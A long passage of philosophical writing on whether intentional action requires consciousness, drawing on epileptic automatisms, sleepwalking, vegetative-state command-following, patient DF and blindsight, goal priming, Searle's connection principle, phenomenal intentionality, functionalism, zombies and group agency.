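Epileptic seizures can also produce automatisms. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), Wilder Penfield described a pianist who sometimes had a seizure while practising and, after a brief interruption, went on playing. Another patient could have a seizure while walking home from work and continue through busy streets. He might realise later that he had had a seizure only because he could not remember part of the journey. A third kept driving during seizures, but sometimes discovered that he had gone through red lights.

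John Searle used these cases in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) to explain what consciousness is for. He took the patients to be entirely unconscious and thought they could carry on because they were doing things they already knew how to do. He said they had lost the flexibility and creativity of ordinary behaviour. The pianist could get through a familiar piece, but presumably couldn't have worked out a new interpretation. Penfield likewise thought a person in this state couldn't make completely new decisions.

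Block objected in his 1995 paper that Searle had moved from one kind of consciousness to another. The patients clearly had trouble thinking about what they were doing and using information freely, so they lacked some access consciousness, but it doesn't follow that they felt nothing. The pianist may have heard every note, and the man walking home may have been conscious throughout and forgotten part of the walk, as seems to happen with some sleepwalkers. It also isn't clear how rigid the behaviour was. The man's route may have been routine, but he must have adjusted his steps to avoid other pedestrians, who weren't in the same places every day.

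### Levy on a person's wider values

Neil Levy argues in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that Parks wasn't to blame for his attack because it didn't express his values. Levy relies on the theory that information becomes conscious when it is available to many systems in the brain at once. Someone who is conscious of holding a knife can compare what he is about to do with everything else he believes and cares about, including his affection for the person in front of him. Without consciousness, Levy argues, something in the surroundings sets off a learned sequence of behaviour, which then runs with little influence from the person's other attitudes.

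This is a plausible account of why we should excuse Parks, who seems to have had no reason to hurt people he was fond of. But a person can still do something that doesn't express his wider values. A man who snaps at his daughter after a bad day may not be expressing what he cares about either. Levy can answer that the father was able to compare his words with his other attitudes. That ability matters for whether we should blame him, but it is less clear why it should matter for whether he spoke.

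Levy's argument is also about the availability of information, not what anything feels like. A philosophical zombie would have the same information available to the same systems, so the argument doesn't show that a zombie couldn't act, or even that it couldn't act on its values.

### When the behaviour is flexible

To use an automatism as proof of unconscious intentional action, we would have to show both that the person had an intention and that she experienced nothing. Evidence for one tends to undermine the other. Castelnovo and colleagues mention a man who, as a sleepwalking boy of ten, threw a butter dish out of the window because he thought it was a bomb. This looks intentional precisely because we know what he was dreaming. In the episodes for which Cataldi's patients reported no experience, they mostly looked startled or puzzled, glanced around and said a few words. One sat up in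 bed looking frightened but afterwards thought he had merely turned over. It is hard to identify an intention in behaviour like that.

So a person whose behaviour is flexible may well be conscious, and if she isn't conscious, her behaviour may be only a reflex or a routine. Cataldi and colleagues give this dilemma some support, as they found more complex behaviour mainly in longer episodes and when patients reported an experience. Episodes in which the behaviour clearly matched the report lasted 37 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for episodes without experience. But most of the episodes were brief and nobody left the bed, so we can infer little from the study about people who cook or drive during an episode.

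The dilemma has less force if routine behaviour can be intentional, as it seems to be when waking people act from habit. If a pianist plays a familiar piece intentionally on an ordinary evening, we need a reason to deny that he acts intentionally when he plays the same notes during a seizure. Searle could say that on an ordinary evening the pianist would stop if he smelled smoke. That may be a good reason, but it concerns how the pianist would respond to a change in his circumstances. It shows that intentional action requires experience only if nothing else could make him responsive in that way, and evidence about human brains can't establish that.

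It also doesn't help someone who thinks that an agent must experience the action itself. In about 40 per cent of the episodes that Cataldi's patients could describe, the experience had no apparent connection with their behaviour or was incompatible with it. A woman who searches her bed while dreaming of a landscape is conscious, but not of searching. This evidence should be treated with caution, because Castelnovo and colleagues suggest that some patients may have reported a dream from before the episode.

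Sexual behaviour during sleep is probably the hardest case for the dilemma, because it can be complex and involve another person, yet patients rarely report any experience. Castelnovo and colleagues describe a man who woke during intercourse and found he was wearing a condom, with no memory of putting it on. Putting on a condom takes several steps in the right order and serves an obvious purpose, but he may have been conscious and forgotten. Only four of the 24 patients in that series could even partly regain full consciousness soon after an episode, so the others would have had difficulty reporting what they had experienced.

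Even a clear case would not count against the weaker requirement on the agent, since sleepwalkers are conscious when they are awake.

### Following commands without moving

Doctors sometimes infer consciousness from signs of will. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state since a road accident five months earlier. She was awake at times, but her behaviour showed no sign of awareness. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through her house while they scanned her brain. Imagining tennis increased activity in the supplementary motor area, while imagining the house increased activity in areas involved in navigation. The same happened in healthy volunteers. Owen and colleagues concluded that she had decided to cooperate and was therefore aware of herself and her surroundings.

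Critics replied that the evidence didn't establish awareness or a capacity for intention, since the word "tennis" might have set off activity in her motor areas automatically. Owen's group answered that the activity lasted the full half minute, until they told her to rest. That makes a simple automatic response less likely, but it doesn't show that she felt anything.

Her case was not unusual. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports data on 353 adults with severe brain injuries from six centres in several countries. Researchers gave the patients commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" and recorded their brain activity with a scanner, scalp electrodes or both. Of the 241 patients who didn't visibly respond to commands, 60 (25 per cent) had brain activity that showed them following the commands. Slightly more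 than half of those 60 had already shown some other sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The rest had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state.

The test misses many people. Of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands, only 43 (38 per cent) showed a response in the recordings, so a negative result is poor evidence that a patient can't follow commands. The proportion of apparently unresponsive patients who passed ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across centres, which used different tasks and recruited different kinds of patients. Results from the scanner and the electrodes matched only slightly more often than expected by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the patients' awareness may fluctuate, or that the two methods may measure different things.

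The argument from these results to consciousness runs roughly as follows:

1. The patient's brain activity follows commands for half a minute or longer.
2. To follow commands in this way, she must intentionally imagine what the researchers ask her to.
3. Nobody can do something intentionally without being conscious at the time.
4. So the patient is conscious.

The third premise is the claim in dispute about sleepwalkers. Someone who doubts that intentional action requires consciousness can accept that the patient is imagining tennis intentionally and still ask whether she is conscious. She also can't count as evidence that acting requires consciousness, because this argument's only reason for calling her conscious is that she acts. This circularity is easy to miss because of the vocabulary used. *Can she hear me?*, a paper about suffering in such patients, describes "volitional brain activity"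 in response to commands and then calls the condition a dissociation between awareness and visible movement.

Colin Klein rejects the second premise in *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State* (2017). He compares these patients to people with severe akinetic mutism, who can't form and maintain intentions to act but can sometimes follow instructions and answer questions when prompted. He thinks the patients are probably conscious, but for reasons that don't depend on treating them as intentional agents. *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, a blog post about Klein's paper, says the comparison is a reasonable ground for doubting that the patients' responses are signs of agency. It would explain why a patient can keep imagining tennis when told to but never starts anything herself. However, a person who responds only when asked may still be acting,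 and we would need to know more about what happens between the instruction and the response to tell whether these patients are.

The weaker requirement, that an agent be a being that sometimes has experiences, wouldn't support the argument either. The woman in Owen's scanner met it whether or not she was conscious during the scan, because she had been conscious for more than two decades before her accident. To conclude that she was conscious in the scanner, we need the claim that an agent must be conscious at the time of the act.

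Doctors may not need a premise as strong as the third. In healthy people, following an instruction for half a minute normally goes with being conscious, so the same ability in a patient is some evidence of consciousness, even if the ability can occur without it. Azevedo and Andrade (2021), in *The Neuroethics of Agency*, agree that agency is a marker of consciousness in mature, healthy people, but argue that it is a poor one in conditions such as the vegetative state and akinetic mutism. They are right that an injured brain may not work as a healthy one does, which weakens the evidence. But the family of a woman who follows commands still has a good reason to talk to her as if she can hear, because wrongly assuming that she can't would be much worse than wrongly assuming that she can.

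## Unnoticed actions, unconscious vision and automatic goals

A driver who changes gear while listening to the news is clearly conscious, but she may be no more aware of what her hand is doing than a sleepwalker would be. Her case raises the question of how much of an action its agent has to be aware of.

### The carbon copies and the stew

Anscombe held the demanding view that people know their own intentional actions without observation. A man sawing a plank doesn't find out that he is sawing by watching his arm, and if he were unaware of sawing, it would be odd to say he was sawing intentionally.

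Davidson's best-known counterexample is a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding and isn't confident that he is. But Davidson said that if the man is making ten legible copies, he is certainly doing it intentionally.

Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, replies that the example depends on an unstated argument. Nobody can be making ten copies unless he will end up having made them, so the man can know that he is making them only if he knows that he will succeed. Since people can do things intentionally without knowing that they will succeed, he can make the copies intentionally without knowing that he is making them. Stathopoulos thinks a defender of Anscombe could deny that the man makes ten copies intentionally. On this view, he intentionally presses hard and may end up with ten copies, just as a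 runner intentionally runs her fastest and may end up winning. Alternatively, the defender could say that a man who is making ten copies intentionally does know that he will succeed. The first reply is more plausible, although it has the surprising implication that even a champion has never won a race intentionally.

Whoever is right, the man knows that he is writing. Davidson himself accepted that agents must know what they are doing under some description. So the carbon copies are at most a counterexample to Anscombe's claim, not a case of someone acting without any knowledge of what he is doing.

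The cook who spices a stew without thinking about why lacks a different kind of awareness. He presumably knows that he is adding spice, but he doesn't have in mind his desire to improve the taste or his belief that the spice will do so. The man with the carbon paper, by contrast, knows why he is pressing so hard.

### Knowledge, attention and experience

When we say that someone did something "without awareness", we may mean that he didn't know he was doing it, that he wasn't attending to it, or that he had no experience of it. These are different claims. For example, someone can know what she is doing without attending to it. A woman walking to the shops with a friend may not be attending to her walking, but if someone phones and asks what she is doing, she can say at once that she is walking.

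*Conscious Control over Action* (Shepherd, 2015), in a discussion of expert skill, quotes the basketball player Larry Bird as saying that he had often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later. Bird didn't know about the pass as he made it, but he was surely watching the game closely, and he may even have felt the ball leave his hands. Conscious experience and attention to the game were apparently not enough for him to know what he was doing.

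The case of Landry's patient, who had no feeling in his limbs, suggests that people can also know about a movement without feeling it. If he moved his arm with his eyes shut and nobody holding it, he would have been right to think that it was moving. He may still have felt himself trying, so this may not be knowledge without any experience.

It is harder to say whether people can experience things they don't attend to. Anyone who agrees with Block about the pneumatic drill will say they can, and may add that the driver feels the gear lever throughout the news. Someone who thinks experience requires attention can agree with them about everything she does and says, but will deny that she feels the lever.

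### Patient DF and blindsight

Even someone who attends closely to her hand's movements may be unaware of the information that guides them. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale proposed that the brain processes visual information along two main routes. The ventral stream runs to the temporal lobe and supports recognition, thought and conscious seeing. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal lobe and, in their view, unconsciously guides movements as they happen. Philosophers call actions guided by unconscious vision "zombie actions", although the people who perform them are not philosophical zombies.

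Much of the evidence comes from a patient known as DF, who has damage to a part of the ventral stream that processes shape. She can still see colours and textures. When researchers asked her to show the angle of a slot with her hand, she did no better than chance, and she said she couldn't see the angle. But she was about as accurate as healthy people when asked to post something through the slot. She also adjusted her grip to the width of a block as she reached for it, though her reports of its size were no better than guesses.

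People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual information, and say they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field. Some of them can nevertheless move accurately in response to objects there. The argument for zombie action from such patients runs roughly like this:

1. DF reliably turns her hand to match the slot, so in some sense she sees its angle.
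2. She denies seeing the angle, and she is a reliable judge of what she consciously sees.
3. So she sees the angle unconsciously, and this unconscious seeing guides her hand.
4. In healthy people, the same stream guides the hand.
5. So unconscious seeing guides many ordinary actions.

### Wu's defence of zombie action

In *The Case for Zombie Agency* (2013), the philosopher Wayne Wu argued that some of the visual states that directly guide everyday actions are unconscious, though he thought the evidence didn't show that most are. Even Milner and Goodale accepted that the ventral stream helps to control some movements, such as awkward or delayed ones.

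His main argument relies on an experiment with healthy people by Angela Haffenden and Goodale (1998). They used two discs of the same size, one inside a ring of large circles, which makes a disc look smaller, and the other inside a ring of small circles, which makes it look larger. In one task, people reached for a disc with finger and thumb. The lights went out as they began to reach, so they couldn't correct the movement by sight. The widest gap between finger and thumb, which occurs about 70 per cent of the way to the disc, normally depends on the target's size. This gap did not differ significantly between the two discs. In the other task, people first showed with finger and thumb how big the disc looked, and these estimates followed the illusion.

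Wu inferred that the visual state guiding the reach represented the disc as the same size every time, while conscious vision sometimes represented it as a different size. If both states were conscious, the disc would look two sizes at once. It doesn't, so the state guiding the reach is unconscious.

The first step is weak, because the lack of a significant difference in grip doesn't show that the grip was the same. Wu mentioned systematic criticisms of such experiments but set them aside.

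### Why Wu changed his mind

In *Is Vision for Action Unconscious?*, Wu later rejected zombie action as unproven, remarking that it is painful to refute one's own view. To say whether she sees the angle of the slot, DF has to attend to her visual experience and judge it. On Milner and Goodale's account, such judgements depend on the ventral stream. Her denial is therefore evidence that her ventral stream gives her no experience of the angle, which is unsurprising because that stream is damaged. It is not evidence about the dorsal stream, which on the same account guides movement without informing judgement. Wu compares this to judging whether your keys are on the dining table when you are in another room.

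He makes the same point about blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex deprives the ventral stream of its normal input, so patients correctly report that something is missing from their vision, but they can't report on the dorsal stream. His own argument about the discs fails too, because he assumed that people would notice if a disc looked two sizes at once.

A defender of zombie action could insist that any conscious state must be available for thought and report. Wu answers that no experiment could establish this. Researchers would have to make a state inaccessible and show that the experience had gone, but making it inaccessible would remove their only way to check. Similarly, someone who could check a fridge light only by opening the door would have no evidence that it goes off when the door is shut.

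Wu also asks philosophers to take seriously the idea that any visual state that guides an intentional action is conscious. On this view, DF would consciously see the angle of the slot, although she could not think or talk about it. Wu doesn't claim to have shown that the idea is true.

His criticism of the argument from DF's reports is convincing, at least if the two streams are as separate as Milner and Goodale say. But it makes his alternative equally hard to support. If DF's denials aren't evidence that her dorsal stream is unconscious, we can treat her skill with the slot as evidence of consciousness there only if we already accept the principle. Someone who thinks that acting requires consciousness can't rely on the principle without begging the question.

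DF can see the colour of the card she is holding and knows that she is posting it. Even if zombie action occurs, she is unaware only of the information that sets the angle of her wrist. Like the unnoticed corrections in the line-drawing experiment, this would show that people can act without being conscious of everything that guides their movements, but not that she posted the card without experiencing anything.

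### Whether conscious vision helps

Shepherd accepts that people overestimate how much conscious vision controls, but argues that it sometimes guides movements. When people grasped objects on a background that distorted their apparent size, the illusion affected an awkward grip with thumb and ring finger but not the usual grip with thumb and index finger. In another study, people reached for matchboxes, some of which had changed in size although their covers looked much the same. The size people expected affected how they reached and shaped their hands.

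His best evidence comes from a study using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the direction of an arrow's tails changes how long a line looks. People hit a ball towards the point of the arrow. When the experimenters flipped the tails after the swing had begun, the bat's speed when it met the ball changed in line with the illusion. The players seemed to see the target move and to adjust their swing.

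These results show that the information behind an illusion can affect a movement, even one already under way. They don't quite show that the experience affects it, because a single unconscious process might produce both the experience and the adjustment. Shepherd calls it ad hoc to say that the information is unconscious when it matches what people consciously see. That complaint is fair, but we would expect the match whether the experience affects the movement or an unconscious process produces both.

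In his other paper, Shepherd counts an action as under conscious control if conscious states make an important contribution to how well the agent carries it out, whether by helping her revise her plan as she goes or by helping her execute it. He cites a study of experienced golfers who attempted five-foot putts until they missed one, after about 23 successes on average. During the stroke, they kept their eyes fixed on the target for more than 800 milliseconds on successful putts, but for only 560 on the miss. How long they looked before the stroke made no significant difference. This suggests that visual attention matters while the club is moving. Shepherd admits that the control of attention might be unconscious, though golfers seem to focus on the ball deliberately.

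In cricket, the ball reaches a professional batter about half a second after the bowler releases it. The philosopher David Papineau argues that this leaves no time for conscious decisions. Shepherd replies that a batter may still be consciously attending to the ball, and that very fast actions leave little time for unconscious processes either.

If Shepherd is right, consciousness makes some actions better, but that doesn't make it necessary for acting. Similarly, good light helps a golfer putt, though she can still do it at dusk.

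### Goals that people don't know they have

Some psychologists have claimed that people can pursue goals unconsciously. In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues gave people word-search puzzles. People whose puzzles contained words such as "strive" and "attain" did better on a demanding task afterwards than people whose puzzles contained neutral words. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had activated a goal of performing well, which people pursued without realising it. Psychologists call this goal priming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers including Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts (2010) have taken such research to suggest that most of our actions happen automatically and without conscious control.

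The original finding now looks doubtful. Christine Harris and colleagues (2013) tried to repeat it with 98 people and found no effect; people given the neutral words did slightly better on average. A second attempt with 66 people added a five-minute delay, which Bargh's group had reported to strengthen the effect, and also found none. In 2018, 23 laboratories with nearly 4,500 participants tested a related claim, that thinking about professors makes people better at trivia questions than thinking about football hooligans, and found practically no difference.

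A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues is more favourable to priming. It covered 133 studies in which people came across words connected with a goal or an action, and found that the words changed behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was larger for goals that people valued. Weingarten's group thought that selective publication had inflated the average only slightly, but such estimates are uncertain, and an average over many kinds of prime doesn't confirm a particular result that others have failed to repeat. Some primes probably have a small effect, but that is weak evidence for a claim about most of what people do.

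Even if Bargh's result were sound, his participants would have been unaware only that certain words had made them try harder. They knew that they were doing puzzles and had agreed to do them. Similarly, someone may not realise that the music in her headphones is making her run faster, but she knows that she is running.

### Gear changes

Habits are better evidence of unattended action than goal priming is, because they are common and easy to observe outside a laboratory. A driver who changes gear without attending to it still moves the lever in the right direction, in time with her foot on the clutch. She can do it badly, and she is at fault if she wrecks the gearbox.

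The causal theory can count the driver's gear change as her action because changing gear serves her plan to drive to work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this works only if such a plan can trigger the routine automatically.

The gear change is a counterexample to the claim that every action requires awareness of that very action, unless she is faintly aware of it. People do perform actions as parts of longer ones, and changing gear seems as much something she does as driving to work. That makes it hard to defend the claim by saying that the drive is a single action, of which she is aware, and that the gear change is only a part of it. A better requirement would be only that she be conscious of something at the time, which she is, because she can hear the news.

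The habit can also conflict with the conscious plan. On a Saturday, the same woman may set off for the supermarket and find she has taken the turning for her office. She turned the wheel, checked the mirror and gave way to a cyclist, although she had no conscious intention of going to work. Her mistake counts more strongly than the gear change against the idea that each act must carry out a conscious plan.

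Neither case counts against the requirement on the agent, because the driver often makes conscious plans and learned to drive by attending to the pedals.

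## Whether beliefs and intentions must belong to a conscious mind

The driver's wrong turning on a Saturday leaves open whether a being that never experienced anything could act. The main argument that it couldn't starts from the fact that beliefs and intentions are about things. It runs roughly like this:

1. To act intentionally, a being must have states that are about something, such as a belief that the office is to the left.
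2. Nothing is about anything in its own right without phenomenal consciousness.
3. So a being without phenomenal consciousness cannot act intentionally.

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality", although it has no special connection with intending. The second premise includes the words "in its own right" because sentences and maps are about things too, but only because people use them to represent those things. If the wind blew the letters "cat" into the sand in a world without thinkers, the letters wouldn't be about cats.

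The first premise fits the causal theory of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think simple organisms can act without representing anything. The argument leaves that possibility open because it concerns only intentional action.

### Searle's connection principle

Searle defended the second premise in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, and Kriegel (2003) reconstructs his reasoning in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*. We always represent a thing in some particular way, which Searle calls an aspectual shape. A woman can believe that the evening star is beautiful without believing that the morning star is, although both are Venus. She still has this belief when she isn't thinking about it. But according to Searle, the only facts about the belief at those times are facts about her neurons, and these don't determine whether she represents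 Venus as the evening star or as the morning star. He concludes that her belief is about the evening star because, if it were conscious, she would be thinking of Venus as the evening star.

Searle concludes that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could be conscious. He calls this the connection principle. It implies that a being incapable of conscious states could not have beliefs or intentions either.

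Strictly, Searle requires only that an agent could have experiences, and it isn't obvious what "could" means here. Arguably even an amoeba could have been conscious if the world had been different enough. Kriegel suggests that Searle should mean "could, given the actual laws of psychology".

Searle's claim about neurons is the most doubtful step. Neurons also have relations to things outside the head and can carry information about them, much as tracks in the snow carry information about a thief. Searle replies that such relations are too coarse. Whatever links a brain state to rabbits also links it to undetached rabbit parts, but people's beliefs are about rabbits, not undetached rabbit parts. Kriegel answers with a dilemma about what gives a conscious thought its aspectual shape, which Searle doesn't explain. If it is some subtle natural relation between brains and rabbits, an unconscious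 state could presumably have it too. If it isn't natural, Searle has to give up the idea that the mind is part of the natural world. Searle might accept that, but most philosophers would sooner reject his premise.

Critics also complain that potential consciousness explains nothing. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, say that Searle gives no reason why potential consciousness, rather than relative humidity or the time of day, should distinguish real aboutness from fake. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that a state keeps its aspectual shape when it is actually conscious, but that the mere potential to be conscious does not preserve that shape.

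This matters for action because unconscious states are supposed to cause actions. If Davidson's cook adds spice because he unconsciously wants a better taste, the content of his desire should help explain why his hand moved. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that Searle's view is incompatible with unconscious mental causation, because Searle denies that aspectual shape exists in objective phenomena such as brain states. Searle can say that the capacity to produce conscious thoughts is a real feature of neurons, just as fragility is a real feature of a glass. But the cook didn't have the conscious thought, and it is hard to see how merely being able to have it could have moved his hand.

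Fodor and Lepore have a more technical objection. Whether a state is a doubt or a belief depends partly on what it does, and becoming conscious can change what a state does. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, her guesses tend to share its first letter and number of syllables. Once she remembers the word, she can simply say it. The conscious memory may therefore be a different state from the earlier unconscious one, just as a particular whisper perhaps could not have been a shout. If so, some unconscious states are about things but could not themselves have been conscious. This would be a problem for Searle's claim about individual states, but not for the claim that an agent must be capable of consciousness. Fodor and Lepore find it plausible that there can't be "intentional zombies", creatures whose states are about things but who can't be conscious, though they don't think Searle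 has explained why.

### Phenomenal intentionality

Other philosophers have tried to explain the connection by starting from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines the phenomenal intentionality theory as the view that some states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them, and that all other states that are about things derive their aboutness at least partly from these.

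Horgan and Tienson (2002) ask you to imagine a being, perhaps a brain in a vat, whose experiences exactly match yours throughout its existence. If you seem to see a picture hanging crooked, so does your duplicate, and in each case the experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture there. Experience therefore seems to be enough to make a mental state about something. They think the same holds for thoughts. "Visiting relatives can be boring" sounds the same whether it is about relatives who visit or about going to see them, but understanding it one way feels different from understanding it the other way. They also say that when someone goes to a cabinet for a tool while talking about philosophy, there is something it is like for her to think that the tool is there, although she doesn't put the thought into words.

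Not everyone who looks for this finds it. Robert Wilson reported that he had the thought that George Bush was president twice. The first time he had images of a televised speech, and the second time he noticed nothing distinctive. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that there isn't enough reason to think experience determines even perceptual beliefs.

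Even if Horgan and Tienson are right about duplicates, they have shown only that experience is sufficient for aboutness, while the second premise says that it is necessary. Defenders of that premise argue that the physical facts don't settle what a person means. Saul Kripke imagined a rule called "quus", which gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. By either rule, 20 and 30 make 50, but 60 and 2 make 62 by plus and 5 by quus. Nothing about a person's brain, finite dispositions or surroundings seems to determine that she means plus rather than quus, and defenders say that her experience does.

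This works only if there is a distinctive experience of meaning plus, which is controversial. And if experience settles what we mean but the physical facts don't, then the physical facts don't settle what we experience either, and physicalism is false.

Acting may not require such precise content. In Kriegel's example, a fish flees from a whale. There may be no fact about whether its brain state carries the information that a whale is coming or that undetached whale parts are, but the state explains the fish's flight either way. People's actions sometimes depend on finer distinctions. The woman who turns on the light is not trying to alert the burglar, so something in her must distinguish the two results. But her behaviour could reveal this difference. If the switch stopped working, she would look for another lamp, whether or not a burglar was in the next room. Most differences in content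 that behaviour can't reveal don't affect what anyone does.

### What people believe when they are not thinking of it

She probably flips the switch without thinking that it controls the light. Any theory that says beliefs get their aboutness from experience has to explain how her belief can be about the switch at such times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers. Searle takes the belief to be a disposition to have conscious thoughts. Horgan and Tienson think it gets its content from its functional relations to her conscious states. In later work, Kriegel says that a belief like hers has a certain content if an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the other facts, would be disposed to ascribe it that content. Angela Mendelovici thinks that such beliefs are not, strictly speaking, about anything and represent things only in a derived sense.

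These answers create a problem for the argument from content. If Mendelovici is right, and acting intentionally requires states that are about things in the strict sense, then much of what people do because of beliefs they aren't thinking about isn't intentional. The obvious remedy is to let derived content be enough for acting. But the second premise concerns only states that are about things in their own right, so the argument would then rule out an agent without experience only if derived content always comes from the agent's own experiences. Searle holds that it does, as do Horgan and Tienson. On Kriegel's later view it apparently needn't, because the interpreter can be someone else and only has to be possible.

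The theory's scope is another difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as a claim about all actual states with content, not all possible ones, so it could be true even if an unconscious agent is possible.

### Unconscious representation in cognitive science

Cognitive scientists explain how people see and speak by ascribing to them representations that they can't bring to mind, such as rules of grammar or the dorsal stream states that help someone align their hand with a slot. These explanations often succeed, which is a reason to think that the states really are about nouns or angles. Searle denies that they are, since most of them could not become conscious, and he accepts that this puts him in conflict with cognitive science. Mendelovici sees less of a conflict, because everyone can agree that the states respond to things in the world, help produce behaviour and are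 useful to treat as representations. Martin Davies suggested that there may be two kinds of aboutness, only one of which depends on consciousness.

Whoever is right, this research doesn't count against the requirement on the agent. As Fodor and Lepore point out, all the unconscious states that cognitive scientists posit belong, as far as anyone knows, to creatures that are at least sometimes conscious.

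The philosopher Declan Smithies, in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, thinks there are good empirical reasons to reject the link between consciousness and aboutness. He still argues that a being without consciousness has no beliefs, because he thinks belief is tied to rationality and rationality is tied to consciousness. Adam Pautz has similarly argued that experience helps determine what it is rational for someone to believe, which in turn helps determine what she does believe. For example, seeing beer in the fridge gives someone a reason to believe it is there. A critic can answer that a reliable unconscious signal might provide a reason too, so this argument also depends on a disputed claim about what experience contributes.

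### Defining intentions by what they do

Functionalists about belief and intention argue for the opposite conclusion:

1. A state is an intention because of what it does, such as guiding planning and movement.
2. A being without experience could have states that do this.
3. So a being without experience could have intentions.
4. If its intentions caused its movements in the right way, it would act intentionally.

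The first premise needs care because no single mental state has fixed effects. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there only if she wants a beer. David Lewis's solution was to define all mental states together. We write down what everyone knows about how these states interact, then replace each mental term with a variable. A small part of the result might be that there are states b, d and i such that light from a beer in the fridge normally causes b, a shortage of water in the body normally causes d, b and d together normally cause i, and i normally moves the body to the fridge. Anything with states that fit the complete description has beliefs, desires and intentions.

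Block rejects this as an account of consciousness but accepts it for beliefs. His example is Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek* with the same commonsense psychology as a person but a silicon brain. Block thinks Data has beliefs, though we may have no idea how to find out whether Data is conscious.

Smithies points out that beliefs produce conscious judgements as well as behaviour, and he prefers to define them by the judgements. Galen Strawson's "Weather Watchers" are intelligent creatures rooted to the ground, who have sensations and thoughts about the weather but can't behave in any way. If the example is coherent, a being can have beliefs that never affect its behaviour.

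It doesn't follow that a being must make judgements to have beliefs, and when we explain action, we have good reason to give more weight to behaviour. Christopher Peacocke describes an academic who sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones but consistently votes as if they were worse. Smithies says that she may have inconsistent beliefs, or may believe the degrees are equally good and fail to act on that belief. On his second description, we still have to explain her votes. Whatever state explains them plays the role that theories of action assign to belief, even if she would never judge its content to be true.

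Functional role might not be enough to determine what a state is about, so some philosophers add links to the world. On a causal theory, a concept is about cows if cows cause it to occur in the right way. On a biological theory, a state is about whatever natural selection gave it the function of indicating, so it can misrepresent things, much as a heart can fail to pump. Woodward replies that the "real problem" is that causal relations can't by themselves make a state about anything. That may be true, but a defender of the causal theory will want to know how experience does. Some phenomenal theorists say that we can't conceive of someone having a reddish experience without representing red. That claim is about the content of experience and doesn't rule out other sources of content.

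### A zombie fetches a beer

Suppose a philosophical zombie comes home on a hot day. It opens the fridge, moves the milk to reach a beer, and looks for a bottle opener when it can't twist off the cap. If someone has told it that the beer is gone, it goes to the shop instead.

The theories disagree about this behaviour. The table is based on the assumptions that the theories apply to imaginary as well as actual beings, and that nothing could make the zombie conscious.

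| Theory | Does it believe there is beer in the fridge? | Does it fetch the beer intentionally? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's connection principle | No, as none of its states could be conscious | No |
| Horgan and Tienson's theory | No, as it has no experiences from which its states could get their content | No |
| Mendelovici's theory | No, as only experiences are strictly about anything | No |
| Kriegel's ideal interpreter | Perhaps, in a derived sense | Perhaps |
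| Causal and biological theories | Yes, if its states have the right links to beer | Yes |
| Functionalism about belief | Yes | Yes |

Under a biological theory, the zombie's origin also matters. A zombie that formed by chance a minute ago would have no states with functions that came from natural selection, so it might have no beliefs even if it moved in exactly the same way. Ginet's reason for denying that the zombie acts would be different, since he thinks that willing is itself an experience. Whether the zombie can want a beer if it feels nothing is a separate question.

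Philosophers who deny that the zombie has beliefs can still predict its movements by treating it as if it had them. Colin McGinn tentatively suggested that unconscious states get all their content from such interpretation. Kriegel explains that an unconscious interpretation would then need another interpretation to give it content, and so on until one was conscious. If McGinn is right, no state would have content in a world where everyone was a zombie. Philosophers who think content can come from causal links avoid this regress, because the zombie's states would not need an interpreter.

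In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reported in Fischer and Sytsma's *Zombie Intuitions*, about 60 per cent of philosophers called zombies conceivable and 16 per cent called them inconceivable. Fischer and Sytsma found that people's judgements about these beings depended partly on whether the description used the word "zombie" or "duplicate". They think the word "zombie" reminds people of the zombies in films, and that this association influences them even when they know it is irrelevant. People also associate film zombies with a lack of free will, so the word might make us too quick to deny that the creature at the fridge is acting.

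Even if we can conceive of the zombie's body going to the fridge without any experience, conceiving of the zombie as believing that there is beer inside is a further step. Smithies accepts that a functional duplicate without consciousness is conceivable but denies that it would have beliefs. Being able to take the further step coherently would show only that the concepts of belief and intention don't include experience. A person who knows no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, but such water is impossible. Having an intention might similarly turn out to require experience, even if we can't learn this from the concept alone.

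### Firms that decide

Firms and other groups may be actual agents that have no experience of their own. Suppose three directors agree that their firm should open a shop only if there is enough demand and the firm can afford the rent.

| Director | Enough demand? | Affordable rent? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
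| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent with the agreed rule, a problem that philosophers call the discursive dilemma. If the firm votes on the first two questions and lets the results settle the third, it will open the shop even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The decision then guides what the firm does, as managers sign a lease, hire staff and change the plan if costs rise. Christian List and Philip Pettit have used cases like this to argue that a group can be an agent with attitudes of its own.

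On a functionalist account, the firm can intend to open the shop. The firm presumably has no experiences of its own, so it would be a counterexample to the claim that an agent must have them.

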